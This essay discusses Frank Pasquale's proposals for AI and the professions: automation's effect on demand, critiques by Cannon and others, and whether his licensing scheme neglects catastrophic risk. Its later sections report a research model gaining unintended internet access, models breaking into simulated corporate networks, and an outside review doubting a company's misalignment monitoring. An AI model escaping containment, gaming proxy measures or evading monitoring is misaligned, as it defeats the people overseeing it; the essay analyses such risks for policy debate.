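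A worker's wage is also revenue for the businesses where she shops. A single hospital that replaces its nurses lowers its costs and barely affects local trade, but if employers everywhere do the same, many households have less to spend and other businesses lose sales. In *Money on the Left*, Pasquale calls this the paradox of thrift, after John Maynard Keynes's idea that if everyone tries to save, everyone can end up poorer. In *To Replace or Respect*, a review of Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee's *The Second Machine Age*, he adds that people who must underbid one another for work will be too frightened to spend, which could set off a deflationary spiral.

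Chappe, an economist, argues in her review of Pasquale's book that if automation moves income from workers to the owners of machines, total spending may become too low to sustain growth, because rich households spend less of each extra dollar than poor ones do. This fits with Vaheesan and Pasquale's suspicion that shareholders would keep the savings from automation.

However, the savings can still be spent. If competition forces the hospital to cut its prices, patients have more to spend on other things. Owners may invest their profits, which also creates demand. Spending falls only if the money sits idle and the government does nothing about it.

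Pasquale draws on modern monetary theory, which holds that inflation, not debt, limits how much a state that issues its own currency can spend. He would have governments use that freedom to pay for human care and teaching. But a government that can afford this could also support consumer spending after automation, through cash payments or other public jobs. The demand argument is therefore a good reason to worry about lost incomes, but no particular reason to preserve radiologists' jobs.

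### Lincoln Cannon on what robots cannot do

Pasquale told Joseph that some differences between people and machines matter however capable the machines become. A child can leave a talking toy in a closet for days without hurting it but might hurt a classmate by neglecting them, and children learn to care about others by discovering this. He also thinks an AI judge would lack legitimacy because it could not understand what its sentences did to people.

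Lincoln Cannon, a transhumanist, favours using technology to enhance human beings. In *What Robots Can Do*, Cannon (2020) accepts the aim of Pasquale's first law, which is to spread power widely, but calls his limits on machines prejudice. He argues that software also has a body, made of silicon instead of carbon, and that nobody can know that a machine will never feel anything. We cannot even prove that other people have feelings, he says, so we give them the benefit of the doubt. He wants Pasquale to claim only that present machines are less complex than people, not that they differ in kind. He thinks this would shift policy away from banning AI teachers and towards better emotional education, whether the teacher is a person or a machine.

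Cannon overstates some of Pasquale's claims. He says Pasquale argues that machines deserve less esteem than animals because they are less risky. In the interview, Pasquale does say that a robot dog will never bite a stranger or run up vet bills, but he gives this as the reason it would appeal to an efficiency-minded owner. Pasquale's line about care, "Care is only care if it can be abandoned", is closer to Cannon's version. Cannon replies that people seldom abandon care without a reason either.

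Cannon is right that Pasquale cannot rule out machines someday having feelings. But someone could doubt this without being prejudiced, since running on physical hardware is no evidence of feeling. Pasquale has no known reply to Cannon, and he does not need one for most of his proposals. For example, a law about who may teach children in the next decade can be based on how present machines affect children.

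Don Howard, a philosopher at Notre Dame, discusses Pasquale's book in a set of lecture slides, *Frank Pasquale. New Laws of Robotics* (2021). According to Howard, Pasquale argues in the eighth chapter that people's social, cultural and historical surroundings make them different in kind from robots. Howard answers that any two people also differ in their surroundings, and that such differences do not settle which roles a robot should have, so people still have to choose.

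### If the machine were better

In the 2020 interview with Vaheesan, Pasquale said that no robot or AI was "anywhere near the competence of the median teacher". AI has advanced too far since then for the remark to support a rule today. The remark is also hard to reconcile with his view that professional work has no single measure of success. Without one, it is hard to say how competent the median teacher is or how close a machine comes. The claim makes sense only if the machine is worse at nearly everything teachers do.

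Pasquale also said that even if AI improved, teachers should stand between pupils and educational software as doctors stand between patients and prescription drugs. That comparison supports a more flexible rule than the first law, because pharmacies sell many medicines, such as aspirin, without a prescription. By the same reasoning, pupils might not need a teacher's supervision to use a spelling program.

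To test complementarity, the idea that AI should make workers more effective instead of replacing them, researchers have to compare professionals alone, AI alone, and professionals using AI. Pasquale and the Susskinds both cite examples of skin cancer software, but neither example shows how well dermatologists do with the software's help. The Susskinds cite a Stanford system from 2017 that could tell from a photograph whether a skin lesion was cancerous as accurately as leading dermatologists. Pasquale's review cites firms that had to stop advertising skin cancer apps because the Federal Trade Commission found too little evidence that the apps worked. These examples are compatible, since a system that does well on a researcher's photographs may fail on photographs that patients take themselves.

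If dermatologists using software diagnose more accurately than either the software or dermatologists alone, the first law costs patients only the doctor's fee. If the software is most accurate on its own, perhaps because doctors overrule its correct answers, patients also get less accurate diagnoses under the law. A trial in schools would need to run longer and test pupils without the AI at the end, because pupils can finish more exercises with its help and still learn less.

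Employment figures cannot replace such trials. Pasquale's review cites the economist James Bessen, who found that the number of American paralegals grew robustly after the late 1990s even as software for searching legal documents became a billion-dollar business. This is good evidence against assuming that there is a fixed amount of work. But the software may still have replaced people on each case while cheaper searches led lawyers to search more documents. A fall in white-collar jobs would be just as ambiguous, because high interest rates or earlier overhiring could also cause it. Bessen's figures also predate AI that could draft a legal argument. The Susskinds reply that machines may take the new tasks too, which a count of past jobs cannot rule out.

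Several of Pasquale's arguments would survive a trial that the machine won.

| Argument for keeping the professional | Does it need humans to perform better? | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Machines cope badly with unusual cases | Yes | AI matching professionals in ordinary practice |
| A skilled person must take over when a machine fails | Partly | Very rare failures, or a reliable automatic backup |
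| People disagree about the goal | No | Letting those affected choose the goal themselves |
| Professions spread power over technology | No | Other ways for workers and clients to share control |
| Lost wages reduce spending | No | Public spending that makes up the loss |
| Someone must answer for the decision | No | Liability and appeals that work without a professional |

Pasquale and ICLE also disagree about accountability. American lenders must give specific reasons when they refuse credit. ICLE objects that this rule discourages lenders from using opaque models, even ones that predict repayment better, and does not directly ensure that similarly qualified groups get loans at similar rates. Pasquale thinks an explanation that people can understand matters in itself. He writes that nobody should lose access to benefits, or go to jail, "simply because a computer said yes or no".

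A machine's accuracy does not satisfy the duty to give reasons, but that duty is separate from the question of whether a person or a machine does the work. Pasquale himself prefers strict liability where machines replace people, which assumes that some replacement will happen and makes the developer pay for the mistakes. His review also objects to red-light cameras that issue tickets drivers cannot dispute. A right to contest a ticket before a human judge would meet most of that objection while still letting cameras issue tickets.

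## Does his approach neglect catastrophic risk?

Most of the critics so far think Pasquale would regulate too much. Writers on catastrophic risk could complain that he would regulate too late and focus on the wrong dangers. They worry that AI could cause mass death or a lasting loss of human control, either through human misuse or by acting on its own. Pasquale takes some of these dangers seriously and doubts others.

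### What Pasquale has said

In December 2020, on Money on the Left, Pasquale called for an end to the development of "killer robots". When one side builds them, he argued, the other feels it has to invest too, and the first side then spends even more. He also thinks people who inflict violence should face some danger themselves, which they avoid in a remote-control war.

Pasquale was much less worried about machines overtaking humanity. Some futurists expect a "singularity", a point at which machines surpass human intelligence. He rejected the inventor Ray Kurzweil's hope of reproducing people as machines, and said "I can't see that" about the idea that robots will survive in the universe better than people. He complained that professional futurists deal in a "far flung speculative future", and preferred the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's picture of train journeys and public gardens.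 But he was mainly criticizing the promise that technology will rescue everyone, and did not discuss the warning that it might kill everyone.

The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the US president, lists Pasquale as a member in its first annual report (NAIAC, 2023). In April 2023, he and three colleagues published a separate statement, *Member Perspective* (Haven, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2023). They asked Congress to protect people from AI harms "already identified" by researchers, starting with a privacy law. They also wanted the committee to examine policing, low-wage workers managed by algorithms, and humanlike AI in care and education. Their two-page list of priorities does not mention catastrophic risk, but this omission does not mean they deny the risk.

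NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023), published in October 2023, makes the familiar charge that talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms. It says that arguments about existential risk "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks". It would be wrong to attribute this charge to Pasquale, because the statement does not list the members who approved it and the committee's membership list of May 2024 does not include him. Also in October 2023, the committee published NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), which includes superintelligent AI with the wrong values among the possible long-term risks and licensing among the possible responses.

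In the licensing article, published that November, Malgieri and Pasquale warn that "worse problems are highly likely in the future", but they have different problems in mind from those that concern safety writers. They use "runaway AI" to describe a medical prediction that seems helpful at first but ends up stigmatising the people it describes.

Pasquale gave his clearest statement on catastrophic risk in a 2024 Spanish interview with Zafra, *Necesitamos una inteligencia artificial al servicio de los humanos*. He said he did not think the singularity was near, and that many people had a commercial interest in encouraging others to think it was. He named surveillance and the unpaid use of people's work as training data as the two biggest risks at the time. He also expected another "AI winter", a period of disappointment and falling investment, relatively soon. But he thought AI and robotics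 would contribute to some very ugly political regimes within five to ten years, and he called the combination of AI and nuclear weapons incredibly dangerous.

Pasquale doubts that superhuman machines are close, and he suspects the motives of some who say they are. Neither claim rules out the danger. He comes closer to calling catastrophic risk a distraction when he ranks surveillance first, but he does not tell anyone to stop studying catastrophe. He has no known statement on longtermism, the view that protecting the distant future should be a leading moral priority, and none on superintelligence since 2024.

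The one change he describes is about war. In his book, he hoped that the countries spending the most on weapons would start spending less. After Russia invaded Ukraine, he called de-escalation a fading ideal, because he could hardly imagine the war ending without more advanced technology on Ukraine's side.

### The safety writers' case

Writers on AI safety do not seem to have answered Pasquale by name. Their published arguments still apply to much of what he proposes.

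Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described the basic worry to the US Senate in July 2023. He said the problem is how to "maintain power, forever, over entities that will eventually become more powerful than us" (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). Pasquale's remark about commercial interests does not answer this worry, because Russell is a university researcher and a warning can be true even if somebody profits from it.

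Noam Kolt (2024), a legal scholar, uses "algorithmic black swans" to mean disasters from unsafe AI that are hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. One of his examples is drug-discovery software, which someone could repurpose to design chemical weapons. A company could show that such software was accurate and did not discriminate. Malgieri and Pasquale's appropriateness requirement would limit the company to medical uses, and their security requirement might make the software harder to steal. But none of their five requirements explicitly covers how much damage the software could do if someone misused it.

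A law review article, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), similarly criticises existing regulation for addressing separate problems such as consumer safety, cybersecurity and privacy while ignoring the threat to humanity. The same criticism could also be made of a licence modelled on the GDPR.

A weaker objection concerns Pasquale's four laws. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, explains why Asimov's laws would not make AI safe. "Harm" is too vague to program, since a robot might lock you indoors to keep you out of traffic, and no list of rules deals with competitive pressure, proxy gaming (scoring well on a measure while missing its purpose) or goal drift (a system's aims changing over time). Pasquale also finds Asimov's laws vague, and addresses his own to people instead of machines. He shares two of these last three worries, since his third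 law is about competitive pressure and his complaint about badly chosen targets is close to the worry about proxy gaming. He says less about goal drift. His fourth law requires creators to prevent bad outcomes as a system changes, but does not explain how.

Some people who take transformative AI seriously would object that Pasquale's licences come too early. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock assume that AI might bring change as large as the Industrial Revolution within about ten years, and that nobody yet knows which rules it will need. They argue that strict rules now could drive development to countries with less oversight, but that waiting is also risky because a competent agency takes years to build. So they want governments to prepare by setting reporting requirements, protecting whistleblowers, writing legal definitions that officials can update quickly, and building the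 capacity to test models before deployment. They expect taxpayers to pay most of the cost and AI companies very little.

Pasquale wants much of this as well. He told Zafra that governments need programmers as good as the best at Microsoft or Google, and that a tax on technology should pay for them. The disagreement is over whether firms should already need permission. Winter and Bullock's reason for not requiring it yet is weak for hiring software, because regulators can recognize and measure discrimination. It is much stronger for frontier models, where a law passed today could commit regulators to the wrong tests.

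### A model that was not for sale

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access. Malgieri and Pasquale wrote three years earlier, so readers can only infer whether their licence would have covered the episode.

They would make a provider certify a high-risk system before it "is commercialized". OpenAI was not selling this model, so under that wording it would not have needed a licence. The gradual version of the scheme, which might begin with systems affecting more than a million people, would not have covered the model either.

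Malgieri and Pasquale define licensing more broadly elsewhere in the article. They write that products and activities are unlawful until whoever wants to "develop, sell, or use them" has shown otherwise. If developing includes training, OpenAI would have had to apply for a license much earlier. But they list high-risk AI by field of use, such as education or border control, and a research model may not have one yet. Extending the scheme to all AI, as some passages do, would cover such a model, but it would also create the economy-wide regulator that Thierer and Chilson object to.

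If an examiner had looked at the model anyway, the security requirement would have come closest to covering the problem. She could have stretched it to cover a model that gets onto the internet, but it would not have required her to check whether the model could break into other computers or whether the laboratory could contain it. If the weakness was in the laboratory's network, she might not have found it by testing the model alone.

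The scheme as written would therefore probably have missed the incident. An amendment would be easy to draft. It would require a licence before a company trains its most powerful models, and add a requirement on dangerous capabilities and containment. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, already asks for audits before training in *FLI on a Statement on AI Risk and Next Steps*, as part of a licensing system for the most powerful AI. Winter and Bullock's whistleblower protections would also work before release, and would not require anyone to define a licence.

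OpenAI has since cut frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. It also introduced safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe, and a review before a model moves from research to staff use and then to release. A safety case closely resembles the justification Malgieri and Pasquale want, because the developer must make an argument before going ahead. However, OpenAI adopted these rules for itself, while a public authority would judge the argument under Malgieri and Pasquale's scheme.

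### Common ground, and a possible reply

The two camps agree on more than the distraction argument implies. Like Malgieri and Pasquale, the Future of Life Institute would put the burden of proof on developers. In *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, the institute and Encode Justice, a youth organisation, backed a federal licence for both general-purpose AI and high-risk uses of narrower systems, with the strictest scrutiny for the most capable models. Both organisations reject the "false choice" between present harms and future catastrophes, and their design could include most of what Pasquale wants from a licence.

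Both camps also oppose arms races. Pasquale's examples include landlords' software that files evictions and tenants' software that answers them. Laboratories racing to train the strongest model are in a similar position, since each has a reason to skip precautions if it expects the others to. The institute wants treaties like those on nuclear and biological weapons. Pasquale has lost hope about de-escalation, so he is a less confident ally here than he was in 2020, but he still calls international cooperation on AI and nuclear weapons essential.

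The remaining dispute is about which risks should get attention. AlgorithmWatch, a European advocacy organisation, takes long-term risks seriously but objects to making artificial general intelligence the only focus, which may be close to Pasquale's position. A regulator's staff cannot examine hiring software while they are testing a model for its ability to design weapons. The frontier AI bills before Congress would leave hiring software unlicensed, but this only weakly supports the worry about distraction, because Congress had not licensed hiring software before those bills appeared either.

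Pasquale has no known reply to the charge that he neglects catastrophe, but his writings support one. He and Malgieri want approval in advance partly because some wrongs are too serious to compensate afterwards, and mass death would be the clearest example. They also write that AI which automates constant attempts to break into websites should be "suspect and restricted". Pasquale could therefore treat catastrophic risk as a reason to extend the licensing requirement without believing that superintelligence is near.

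He might add that people who talk of machines escaping control excuse the machines' owners too easily. On the podcast Money on the Left, he answered supporters of rights for robots by asking who would own most of the robots, and guessed it would be a very small group of people. His fourth law would hold those people responsible, which is useful against a careless company but does not help the company stop a system it can no longer control.

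### What the 2026 evidence bears on

Pasquale's forecast of an AI winter has held up badly. In April 2026 an AI model beat the UK AI Security Institute's small, weakly defended test network for the first time. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models then broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards off, faced no active defenders and got extra access through a setup error. Even so, the result makes misuse a more pressing problem than it looked in 2024. Pasquale's claim about the singularity is harder to check, because he did not say how soon would count as near.

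The evidence on loss of control is mixed. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, its models posed little risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their makers did not intend. The evaluation group METR examined the claim in *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026). Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. This fits Pasquale's view that other harms were more urgent, at least for one company's models in one month, but it gives him no reason to expect those harms to remain more urgent as the models improve.

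METR also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In May 2024, NAIAC's *AI Safety* called the evidence for catastrophic risk "for now, largely speculative". Regulators now have actual incidents and company records to examine, and METR's experience supports Pasquale's old complaint that outsiders cannot judge a firm by what it chooses to publish.

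The same review shows a difficulty in using his licence against catastrophic risk, because the developer would bear the burden of proof. If the developer had to rule out misalignment, an authority that shared METR's view would have had to refuse Anthropic a licence, even though METR thought the risk was probably low. If a best guess were enough, the authority would have approved models without much confidence that it could tell safe ones from dangerous ones.
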